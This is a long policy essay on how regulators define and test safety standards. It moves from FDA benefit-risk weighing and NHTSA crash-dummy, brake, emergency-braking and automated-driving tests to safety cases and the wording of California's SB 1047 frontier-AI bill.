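Weighing benefits against risks is easier to defend for natalizumab than for many other dangerous products, because the patients who hoped to walk for longer were also the ones who risked PML. They could read the warning, talk to a doctor, refuse the drug, or stop taking it. If the FDA slightly misjudged how much patients feared PML, each patient could correct the error in their own case.

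Consent has limits even in drug law. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks across all the intended patients, so it may refuse a drug that some of them would choose to take. It would do so if the drug did more harm than good overall and nobody could tell in advance which patients were likely to benefit. Consent is also indirect for children with Duchenne, whose parents decide for them.

Some drugs endanger people who never agreed to take them. An opioid can relieve one person's pain and later kill a relative who finds the bottle. The FDA counts misuse and overdose among people other than the patient when it assesses opioids, and it considers the spread of disease when it assesses vaccines. Its guidance doesn't explain how to weigh one person's pain relief against a stranger's overdose, and neither person's consent settles the question. The omission matters more when most of the people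 at risk are bystanders, as they might be under the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill that borrows the benefit-risk wording.

### Proposals to quantify the weighing

Statisticians have proposed many quantitative methods to support or replace this judgment. Most of these methods estimate how often each benefit and harm occurs, weight each by how much it matters, and add up the results. The weights can come from preference studies, in which patients state what risk they would accept for a given benefit.

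Natalizumab shows both the appeal and the difficulty of weighing benefits and risks numerically. Suppose, ignoring relapses, that one case of PML is as bad as *w* cases of worsening disability. Treating 1,000 patients for two years prevents 120 cases of worsening disability, so the drug does more good than harm if *w* times the number of PML cases is less than 120. At the 2006 estimate of one PML case, *w* must be below 120. At the upper end of the confidence interval, 2.8 cases, *w* must be below about 43, and at the 2015 rate, below about 30. Someone who thought PML was 50 times as bad as worsening disability would therefore have accepted the drug at the 2006 estimate but rejected it at the upper end of the interval.

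The calculation makes the disagreement clearer, but people differ widely over *w*. A 25-year-old with mild symptoms and a 45-year-old who is losing the use of her legs could reasonably choose very different values. An average from a preference study would suit neither, whereas approval with a strong warning lets each decide.

The FDA accepts such analyses and encourages companies to plan them early for drugs with serious expected risks. It does not prescribe a method, and it considers the results "typically not useful in isolation." In its guidance, the agency describes the final decision as inevitably a "qualitative, subjective judgment." Its reasons are mostly practical: a descriptive grid is often enough, a model is only as good as its data and assumptions, and no analysis can make up for a badly designed trial. Patients' enthusiasm also cannot replace substantial evidence that the drug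 works.

The caution is reasonable, since a formal analysis in 2006 would have used a PML rate that was too low by a factor of four. But the reviewers relied on the same rate, and a calculation would at least have shown how high it could rise before the answer changed. Without stated weights, it is also very hard for outsiders to check whether the FDA gives a year of walking, or a death from liver failure, the same weight from one drug to the next.

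## Vehicle standards in "objective terms": the crash-dummy case

The FDA can reject a drug because its reviewers weigh the evidence differently than the company does. Congress tried to spare carmakers that risk. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, every federal safety standard must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and be stated in objective terms. The Act defines motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when they happen. NHTSA applies that broad definition when it writes standards, but carmakers certify their cars only against the standards.

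Judge Ely (1978), in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, described a system in which a company that issued a false certificate could face civil fines of up to $800,000, unless it had used due care and had no reason to know that the certificate was wrong. Even then, it had to recall or fix the vehicles at its own expense.

A company in that position needs to know in advance what the government will measure. Suppose a standard allows a crash dummy's chest to decelerate at no more than 60 g, or 60 times the acceleration of gravity. A maker crashes a car, measures 55 g and certifies the model. NHTSA crashes an identical car with its own dummy and measures 65 g. If both dummies meet the government's specifications, the company has broken the law and could not have known beforehand. If permitted dummies can differ by as much as 10 g, the company can be sure of complying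 only if its own reading is 50 g or less, which is stricter than the published limit.

### The airbag rule

Carmakers made roughly this complaint about Standard 208, which began in 1967 as a requirement for seat belts. By the early 1970s only 20 to 30 percent of occupants used lap belts, and 1 to 5 percent used a lap and shoulder belt together. NHTSA therefore required cars built after August 15, 1975 to provide complete protection through "passive restraints," which work without any action by the occupant. The rule did not mention airbags, but manufacturers said that only airbags could pass its crash tests.

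Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged the rule in the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. They argued first that NHTSA could require only devices that were already developed and ready to install. Judge Peck rejected this in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), because a House committee had turned down an industry proposal to tie the standards to manufacturers' own pace of innovation, and because an agency that had to wait for the industry could do little to improve safety. He held that NHTSA could require performance that companies would reach only by spending more on safety research, but could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business.

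The companies also claimed that airbags did not meet the need for safety because belts worked better. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt died in a crash below 60 miles per hour. But most people did not wear belts, and the court accepted NHTSA's choice.

### Three defects in a dummy

The companies won on the third condition. NHTSA had taken its dummy from a document called J963, which the Society of Automotive Engineers had published. Peck found three gaps in it:

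- The neck could be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, which changed the forces measured on the head.
- The procedure for testing the chest's stiffness was so loose that two acceptable dummies could record very different peak decelerations.
- The document did not specify the head's construction closely enough, so the force reaching the instrument inside could vary.

Engineers already knew all of this. The society had written J963 for a research tool, and its own dummy subcommittee thought people should use it only as a guide. NHTSA had called the dummy the best available but had never claimed that its test was fully objective.

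The court defined "objective" by three requirements. A test must be capable of giving identical results under exactly duplicated conditions. It must show compliance decisively through a rational procedure. Compliance must depend on instrument readings, not on anyone's opinion. The court drew on a House committee report, in which the committee wanted measurement to determine whether a vehicle complied, "without recourse to any subjective determination."

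NHTSA replied that better specifications were on the way. Until then, it would disregard a failed government test if the manufacturer's own properly conducted test showed compliance and the dummies accounted for the difference. Peck called this assurance "illusory" because NHTSA would decide whether both conditions were met, so compliance would still depend on the agency's opinion.

The court struck down the dummy specification in December 1972. It ordered NHTSA to write one that would give comparable results in different laboratories, and to postpone the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time afterward. It also sent the rule's treatment of convertibles back to the agency. A soft-top car could not keep a dummy's arms inside during a rollover, and Congress had not meant to abolish such cars.

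The carmakers also argued that the dummy predicted human injuries poorly, but the court did not rule on that. A dummy that gave the same misleading reading every time could still meet the court's definition of "objective." Whether a standard that used such a dummy met the need for safety would be a separate question.

### The dissent

Judge Miller would have upheld the whole rule. He pointed out that the Act requires a *standard* to be objective and mentions methods of testing compliance separately. He read "objective" to mean only "measurable," and he considered the standard to be the limits on force to the head, chest and legs, which anyone could measure. He thought NHTSA could set the limits first, let the industry help improve the dummy, and publish the final specifications a reasonable time before the rule took effect.

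Both judges thus expected a company to have a complete test before it had to comply, but they disagreed about whether it needed one while it was still designing the restraint. Peck was more persuasive on that point, because engineers who tune an airbag to one dummy may have to start again when the government chooses another. Miller was more persuasive about the majority's insistence on instruments. The rollover test required an observer to see whether any part of the dummy had left the car. Two people watching the same film would nearly always agree, yet a strict reading of the majority's definition would exclude the test.

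### What happened to the restraint rule

NHTSA fixed the defect fairly quickly by publishing detailed specifications for a new dummy in August 1973. Political opposition delayed the rule for much longer.

The court left in place an interim stage of Standard 208 that allowed carmakers to install an "ignition interlock", which kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated it. Chief Judge Wright recounts in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979) that Congress banned interlocks in 1974 and gave itself a veto over any future version of the rule that seat belts alone could not satisfy. In 1976 Secretary of Transportation William Coleman concluded that passive restraints were feasible and would save lives, but he feared another backlash and proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, ordered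 passive restraints in 1977, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year, and Wright's court upheld the order.

The Reagan administration rescinded the passive-restraint requirement in 1981, and the Supreme Court overturned the rescission in *State Farm*. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, filed in a later challenge, describes the rule that finally took effect. Each carmaker had to put passive restraints, either airbags or automatic belts, in 10 percent of the cars it built after September 1, 1986, and in all of them after September 1, 1989. Congress required airbags in a 1991 statute.

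Full passive protection therefore came 14 years after the original deadline, and rewriting the dummy specification took about eight months of that. The ruling may have delayed protection by more than those eight months, because it suspended the rule just as the interlock turned drivers against devices of this kind. But a perfect dummy in 1971 would not have prevented the ban on interlocks, Coleman's hesitation or the rescission.

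### Truck brakes that failed on the road

*Paccar* concerned Standard 121, on air brakes for heavy trucks. The rule required trucks to stop in much shorter distances without locking their wheels for more than a moment. In practice, trucks needed stronger front brakes and an antilock device, a small computer on each axle that briefly released the brake when a wheel began to lock.

Some trucks met the standard easily in trials, but serious problems appeared once companies mass-produced the new systems. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Consolidated Freightways, a trucking company, spot-checked its new trailers and found that 65 percent of the antilock devices malfunctioned. General Motors found 59 percent not working in its own check, and the bus company Greyhound disconnected the devices on delivery. When antilock failed, the stronger front brakes could pull a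 truck to one side or make it jackknife. These checks covered few trucks, but NHTSA had little evidence to counter them. It had done no compliance testing in the year since the rule took effect and had tested only three of the new tractor-trailers for reliability.

Ely held that NHTSA had to establish, with reasonable probability, that a rule did not make the roads more dangerous. The court struck down the stopping distances from 60 miles per hour until the agency had better evidence of how the trucks performed in use. A lasting federal requirement for antilock brakes on heavy trucks did not begin until 1997.

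The court also treated objectivity and practicability as separate requirements. NHTSA specified its test roads by "skid number," a measure of friction between tire and pavement, with 75 for a dry road and 30 for a wet one. The truck makers objected that a road's skid number changes with time and use. The court thought the test was objective, because identical conditions would give identical results, but not practicable, because a company could not keep the conditions constant. To be sure of passing, a company would have to test on a slicker road than the regulation described.

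NHTSA answered that it allowed for this by running its own tests on a stickier surface, with a skid number of 85. The court again refused to rely on an informal assurance. It applied the same reasoning to small companies that turn a bare chassis into a dump truck or garbage truck. These companies could not afford to road-test each vehicle, and NHTSA had suggested that calculations or group tests might show due care. The court told the agency to put an acceptable method in the regulation, because future officials might reject the suggested methods and penalize companies that had relied on them.

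### The meaning of "practicable"

By 1988, Jones could draw several principles from the court decisions besides the need to consider cost. NHTSA can require technology that does not exist yet, as *Chrysler* established. It must also study the economic effects carefully. In another 1972 case, a court set aside a standard for retreaded tires because existing retreads could not pass and the agency had not properly investigated whether the rule would destroy the industry. The court accepted that hardship alone does not make a rule unreasonable. It might have allowed severe economic effects if retreads were unquestionably a major hazard and the rule clearly made them safer.

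Secretary Adams had denied that the Act required him to consider public acceptance, but Wright disagreed, reasoning that a device is hardly practicable if it annoys drivers so much that they disable it. He still upheld the rule because Adams had explained why passive restraints would provoke less resistance than the interlock, which required people to do something before they could drive.

Practicability later helped to justify a weaker rule. In 1984 the government estimated that airbags would add $320 to the price of a car and cost $800 to replace after a crash. Partly because of these costs, and partly because many people distrusted airbags, it let carmakers use automatic belts instead. "Practicable" leaves NHTSA far more discretion than "objective" does, because a judge can ask whether two laboratories would get the same reading but has no comparable way to decide whether $320 is too much.

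### Fair notice and what the test leaves out

Requiring an objective test delays enforcement, because the agency must first develop a reliable one. Miller feared that people would die while NHTSA perfected its dummy. If each year of delay leads to more deaths, using a rough test may be better than waiting for a precise one.

Another danger is that regulators will measure only what they have instruments for. Standard 208's crash tests came to rely on a dummy the size of an average man. The *Chrysler* opinion had mentioned that one supplier still had to solve the problem of how an inflating airbag would affect a child standing near the dashboard. NHTSA did not issue a rule requiring tests with dummies representing children and small women until 2000. By then airbags had killed more than 100 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. Airbags had saved far more people, but the required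 tests had not measured a danger that engineers had known about for nearly 30 years.

The case for objective standards is that they are fair and easy to enforce. A company that risks large fines can find out whether it complies before it sells any cars. NHTSA can enforce the standard by pointing to a test reading, without having to win an argument about the whole design. But as *Paccar* showed, a truck could pass every brake test at the factory and still be dangerous a few months later. The problem was a failure to check the results on the road, which a vaguer standard would not have fixed.

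On balance, the requirement seems justified where a good test exists or engineers can build one in a year or two, as they did with the dummy. It is much harder to justify where nobody knows how to measure the danger, because NHTSA then has no standard to enforce. Tests without legal penalties can fill part of the gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, began its own crash tests in 1995 to encourage designs that went beyond the federal requirements. Carmakers changed their vehicles in response to consumer ratings as well as federal standards.

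### How many lives the standards saved

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019. But the study behind the announcement, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), attributes only 552,174 of those prevented deaths, or 64 percent, to the standards, and the rest to equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily.

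Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* describes the method used for an earlier estimate. Analysts compare deaths in vehicles built just before and just after a technology arrived, then apply the difference to records of fatal crashes. If a device cuts the risk of death by 20 percent and 800 people died in vehicles that had it, about 1,000 would have died without it, so it saved about 200.

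To divide the credit, Simons and colleagues look at how many new vehicles already had the equipment shortly before NHTSA proposed a standard. If 30 percent had it then and all had it two years later, they attribute 30 percentage points to voluntary adoption and 70 to the standard, in that year and every later one. This assumes that voluntary adoption would have stopped at 30 percent, which is implausible for a popular technology. If half of the later adoption would have happened anyway, the standards' share would fall to roughly 276,000 lives. The method also has a smaller error in the other direction, because some early equipment counted as voluntary may not have met the final standard.

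Seat belt use rose from less than 15 percent in 1983 to more than 80 percent by 2007, partly because of state laws and publicity campaigns, but the estimate counts the additional survivors as lives saved by vehicle technology. NHTSA has acknowledged that no database could produce an exact count, according to Jensen, a journalist who examined its earlier figures.

The equipment attributable to the standards cost $586 billion in 2019 dollars, including extra fuel, or about $1.1 million for each life saved. The study values preventing a death at about $11.3 million, so the standards would break even if they had saved only a tenth as many people, without counting any injuries prevented. The estimate covers only cars and light trucks, so it leaves out any effect of the heavy-truck brake rules.

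## Turning vehicle safety into a test: stability control, emergency braking and automated driving

A crash test measures what a collision does to a dummy. Since the 2000s, NHTSA has also written standards for computer systems meant to prevent collisions. These systems are harder to test because they may respond well in one situation and badly in the next. The agency found a way to test electronic stability control, but it is having trouble with automatic emergency braking and has not yet found a test for self-driving cars.

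### Stability control

A driver who swerves at speed can lose control in two ways. In oversteer, the tail slides out and the car spins. In understeer, the car plows ahead even though the driver has turned the wheel. Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is moving, and brakes individual wheels to correct the difference. If the tail starts to slide out, it brakes the outside front wheel, which slows the rotation. In 2007 NHTSA issued Standard 126, which required stability control on all new cars and light trucks by September 2011.

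The test begins by measuring how sensitive the car's steering is. At 80 kilometers (50 miles) per hour, according to CarSim's *The Sine with Dwell Test*, a guide from a vehicle-simulation firm, the steering wheel turns slowly until the car accelerates sideways at 0.3 g. That wheel angle, called A, sets the scale for the rest of the test, so a car with quick steering gets smaller inputs than one with slow steering. The main maneuver, the "sine with dwell," then goes as follows:

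1. The car coasts at 50 miles per hour. A steering robot turns the wheel to 1.5 times A, then back through the center and equally far the other way, in a smooth wave at a rate of 0.7 cycles per second.
2. The robot holds the wheel at that second extreme for half a second (the "dwell") and returns it to the center. The whole movement takes about 1.9 seconds.
3. Instruments record the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is rotating about a vertical axis.
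4. The robot repeats the maneuver with wider turns, adding half of A each time, until it reaches 6.5 times A or 270 degrees, whichever is larger, but never more than 300 degrees. It then does a second series starting in the other direction.

The car's rotation must slow quickly after each run. One second after the steering ends, NHTSA (2014) allows a yaw rate of no more than 35 percent of the peak reached after the steering wheel reversed, and at 1.75 seconds no more than 20 percent. A car that peaked at 40 degrees per second must therefore slow to 14 degrees per second by the first check and 8 by the second. A car that is spinning out will still be rotating much faster than that.

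A car that barely responded to its steering wheel would easily meet both limits but fail to steer around an obstacle, so NHTSA added a minimum sideways movement. When the robot turns the wheel to at least five times A, the car must move at least 1.83 meters (6 feet) sideways within 1.07 seconds of the start of steering. CarSim gives that distance for vehicles rated at up to 3,500 kilograms, and heavier ones must move at least 5 feet.

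All of this deals with oversteer. NHTSA had no workable test for understeer. Understeer is worst on slippery roads, where engineers have trouble keeping friction constant from one test to the next. Carmakers also deliberately build some understeer into the chassis, because ordinary drivers find such cars easier to handle, so a test would have to separate the effect of the chassis from that of the computer.

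The agency wrote an equipment definition instead. The system must be able to brake each of the four wheels separately, measure the yaw rate, monitor the driver's steering, adjust engine power, and use a computer program that limits both oversteer and understeer. If NHTSA asks, the maker must also provide a diagram of the system and an explanation of how the program limits understeer. An inspector can confirm that the parts are there but can't measure whether they handle understeer well. The definition could also exclude a better technology that did not use the brakes.

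The compromise worked because companies had sold stability control since the 1990s, and the agency already had crash records showing large benefits. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2011) explains that the definition and the driving test together were meant to ensure the level of stability associated with those benefits. The test therefore only had to show that a new car had this kind of system, not that such systems save lives.

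NHTSA estimated in 2011 that stability control could prevent 56 percent of fatal rollovers in single-vehicle car crashes and 74 percent of fatal crashes that began with a light truck rolling over. The estimated reduction in fatal crashes of all kinds was roughly a fifth.

### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. NHTSA's Standard 127, issued in May 2024, covers cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. Aftermarket News' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* quotes the main requirements. A car must avoid touching a vehicle in front at up to 62 miles per hour. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian, though at 90 it doesn't have to avoid the crash.

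In the vehicle tests, the target ahead is standing still, moving slowly or braking. The car must stop with no help from the driver at speeds up to 50 miles per hour. In the fastest tests, a driver presses the brake, but too gently. In the pedestrian tests, an adult dummy walks across from the right or runs across from the left, a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars, and an adult dummy stands in the car's path or walks along it. The pedestrian tests go up to about 40 miles per hour, and NHTSA runs some of them in the dark.

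A car fails the test if it touches the target at all. NHTSA chose this rule because even a slow impact can badly injure a pedestrian, and because a collision could damage the target or the car's sensors and spoil the next run. The rule is also very easy to apply, since nobody needs to judge how bad the contact was.

The rule is hard for a system to meet if it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a car avoids contact in 99 percent of runs. Its chance of completing 30 runs without contact is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74 percent. To have a 97 percent chance, it must avoid contact in 99.9 percent of runs. A car might pass the carmaker's test and an identical car fail the government's because of a shadow or a slight change in the camera's view.

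Carmakers say the standard is not practicable. Much of the dispute concerns stopping distance, which rises with the square of speed. Braking hard, at 0.9 g, a car needs about 23 feet to stop from 25 miles per hour, 93 feet from 50 and 143 feet from 62. The system can start braking as late as 0.6 seconds before impact at 25 miles per hour, but at 50 it must start 1.3 seconds before, when an attentive driver might still be planning to steer around the obstacle. Carmakers fear that such early braking will surprise people and cause rear-end collisions.

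In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of the requests to reconsider the rule (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In January 2025, the industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), still petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the title makes the extension sound final, and the public has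 60 days to comment. The agency has also asked for data on practicability and needless braking, which could lead to changes in the requirements themselves.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. But these figures count cars that have a system, whether or not it meets the new standard. The pledge required far less than that standard, since a system could qualify by slowing the car enough in tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour. The spread of automatic braking is therefore weak evidence that carmakers can meet the new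 standard by 2029.

The court in *Chrysler* allowed NHTSA to demand performance that nobody had achieved yet, so the agency could lawfully have kept the date if it thought companies would meet the standard in time. In NHTSA's tests before the rule, a Toyota Corolla hybrid avoided contact in nearly every run with a vehicle ahead, which suggests that at least this part of the standard was achievable. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year once all vehicles complied. The delay could therefore lead to about 700 more deaths over the lifetimes of two years' worth of cars built without the standard, though fewer if companies improve their systems anyway.

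The carmakers' case is stronger on needless braking. Standard 127 has only two tests for it. The car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars, and must not brake hard in either test. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so if every vehicle braked hard for no reason once in 100,000 miles, it would happen over 30 million times a year. A few runs over a steel plate would almost never reveal the fault.

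### How many miles would prove it?

An automated driving system does all the driving without human supervision, at least on certain roads or in certain weather. Its worst failures are much rarer than needless braking. About one person dies for every 100 million miles Americans drive, so an automated car could be several times as dangerous as a human driver and still finish years of testing without a death.

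In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far an automated system must drive without causing a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. They took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A system that causes *r* deaths per mile has a chance of approximately *e*^(−*rn*) of driving *n* miles without one. The test must be long enough that a system with exactly the human rate would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a death. That requires *rn* to equal 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20, and dividing 3.0 by 1.09 per 100 million gives 275 million miles.

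A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would cover about 22 million miles a year and need 12.5 years. A single death would spoil the result, and the fleet would have to reach about 435 million miles to show the same thing. The test would also reject many good systems:

| System's true fatality rate | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of a clean record |
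|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3 | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 1.5 | 22% |
| One-tenth of the human rate | 0.3 | 74% |

A company whose cars were twice as safe as human drivers would fail this test more than three times out of four. Allowing for some deaths makes the test fairer but much longer. Kalra and Paddock found that reliably showing a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles of driving, or 500 years for the same fleet.

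Counting less serious events is faster. Human drivers had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a system's injury rate was no worse. But a system that avoids minor collisions may still make a rare fatal mistake at high speed, so injury figures are only partial evidence about deaths.

Fleets have grown far beyond 100 cars since 2016. By the fall of 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 120 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Evidence on this scale can support meaningful comparisons with human drivers on similar roads. But it accumulates only after the public has shared the roads with these cars for years, so it can't be a condition for letting them start. Companies also keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that both drive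 the same way.

### Testing one skill at a time

NHTSA's own plan is closer to its existing standards. It wants to identify "behavioral competencies," such as responding properly to an emergency vehicle, and write a test for each. Morrison says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that he wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements." Carmakers won with the same fairness argument in 1972. The agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Its first step is a request for public comment, scheduled for October 2026.

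Recent failures show what such tests could catch. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. NHTSA could put a school bus on a test track and check whether an automated car stops. But people knew to test for school buses only after cars had failed to stop for them. Engineers can also tune a system to a published scenario, and a car that stops for a yellow bus in clear weather may not recognize a muddy one at dusk.

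Competency tests are probably worth having anyway, because a system that fails one should not be on the road. Passing them all is much weaker evidence that a system is safe, since the tests cover a tiny share of the situations a car will meet.

### Safety cases

Another approach is to require the company to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

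In part of a safety case for a car, the company might estimate that a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars once every 20,000 miles. If its car hits the pedestrian in 100 of a million simulated encounters, or one in 10,000, the company can expect one such collision per 200 million miles. If one in ten of these collisions is fatal, this hazard adds 0.05 deaths per 100 million miles. The company can add up its other hazards in the same way and compare the total with 1.09. This avoids driving 275 million miles, but the result depends on how realistic the simulator is and whether the list of hazards is complete. Early estimates of reactor risk were wrong partly because they left out some hazards.

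Two bills in Congress would bring safety cases into American vehicle law. U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in February, would bar companies from selling an automated driving system without a safety case. The safety case must support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury." It must describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can drive, the hazard analysis and the results. It must also explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, including detecting pedestrians and school buses, obeying traffic law, and coming to a safe stop when necessary. NHTSA would have to turn the requirement into a vehicle standard by September 30, 2027.

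Companies would certify their own safety cases and give them to NHTSA on request, according to Smart Cities Dive. The agency could prescribe "objective content requirements," so an inspector could check fairly mechanically whether a document had all its parts, but not whether its argument was sound. The bill requires a company to report the "acceptance criteria" it used to judge its system's performance, but as introduced it doesn't say how strict those must be. Companies could submit complete documents whether they aimed for half the human death rate or twice it.

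Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that an earlier draft would let companies put cars on the road without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities." Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that states could not prohibit the sale of a system once its maker had developed a safety case. This gives the objection particular force, because a safety case that no official had read could override a state's ban. NHTSA could still order a recall if it found a safety defect, but usually only after something had gone wrong.

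The other bill deals with trucks and buses and sets a clearer level of safety. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that an automated commercial vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports a vote of 62 to 2 in May, but this was a committee vote, not a vote of the full House as the title suggests. The comparison with human drivers gives the department a definite test, but relying on road data alone to apply it would bring back the RAND problem.

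Neither bill appears to have become law. As of June, the House Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act, according to Peters and colleagues. The truck provisions are part of a large transportation bill that was apparently still pending in mid-November, when *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) described a campaign against it.

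A safety case can also fail because the people writing it already assume the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had recently been completed, but an official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the contractor had left about 40 percent of the identified hazards open, and that those involved had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades. The obvious remedy is independent reviewers with time to look for mistakes, which self-certification doesn't guarantee.

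### The careful and competent driver

Many countries outside the United States apply United Nations rules that combine a safety argument from the maker with outside checks. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a highway while the driver does something else. Before a system can be sold, government authorities must audit the maker's safety work, test the car and approve the system. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

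For some situations, the regulation defines "preventable" using a numerical model of a competent and careful human driver. If another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to react, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 37 miles per hour, the system's original top speed, the car travels about 63 feet before the model driver starts braking. If that driver would still have avoided the crash, the automated system must avoid it too. Engineers can therefore calculate what the standard of care requires, but only for a few highway situations simple enough to model.

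In January 2026, a UN expert group endorsed a broader regulation that would cover automated driving generally, and sent it to its parent forum for adoption. The draft relies on an audit of how the company manages safety, a safety case, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring once the cars are in use. A companion text is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

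Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle cannot legally drive itself until the government authorizes it. The government must also publish a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle is safe enough. Ministers must frame these principles so that authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers," and so that roads in Great Britain will be safer with these vehicles than without them.

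This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If careful drivers killed people at half the average rate, a company would need 550 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars matched them, twice the RAND figure. Companies are unlikely to prove compliance that way before a car goes on sale.

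The phrase may work better for judging particular incidents. British courts convict people of careless driving when they fall below what would be expected of "a competent and careful driver," so judges have long experience of applying it to a missed red light or a late lane change. An investigator could likewise ask whether such a driver would have avoided a robotaxi's collision. The comparison is less helpful for mistakes that people seldom make, and a system could drive better than a careful human in every ordinary situation but occasionally do something no human would.

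The Act gives the government continuing powers to deal with that. The government can require information from the company behind the vehicle, fine the company, and suspend or withdraw the authorization. The company is responsible for how the car drives while it is driving itself. Ministers have aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

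## Safety standards in state and European AI law

Regulators can compare an automated car with a careful human driver, but legislators had no similar benchmark when they wrote rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They borrowed the terms "reasonable assurance," "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" from older law, then mostly dropped them.

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later versions covered only those whose training computation also cost more than $100 million. The bill dealt with "critical harms," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

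### Three wordings of one duty

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill's March 2024 version, under which a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination." To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, or might come close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. A capability was hazardous if causing a critical harm would be significantly harder without the model. The developer certified its determination under penalty of perjury.

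A developer that made the determination was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make it could still train the model, unless an unreasonable risk remained, but needed strong cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. The test was hard to pass for a new kind of model because the developer had to rule out abilities in a model it had not yet built. An Assembly committee removed the exemption in June.

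The committee's own version, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm. As in reactor law, "reasonable assurance" governed the confidence required and "unreasonable risk" governed the level of safety. The bill's only definition of reasonable assurance was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." That ruled out a demand for 100 percent confidence but didn't specify how much confidence was enough. The NRC will not name a percentage either, but it has detailed rules that give its phrase a meaning. California would have needed a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write equivalent rules.

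From 2028, the June version would also have required developers to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. That would have been close to premarket approval, with a private company giving the permission.

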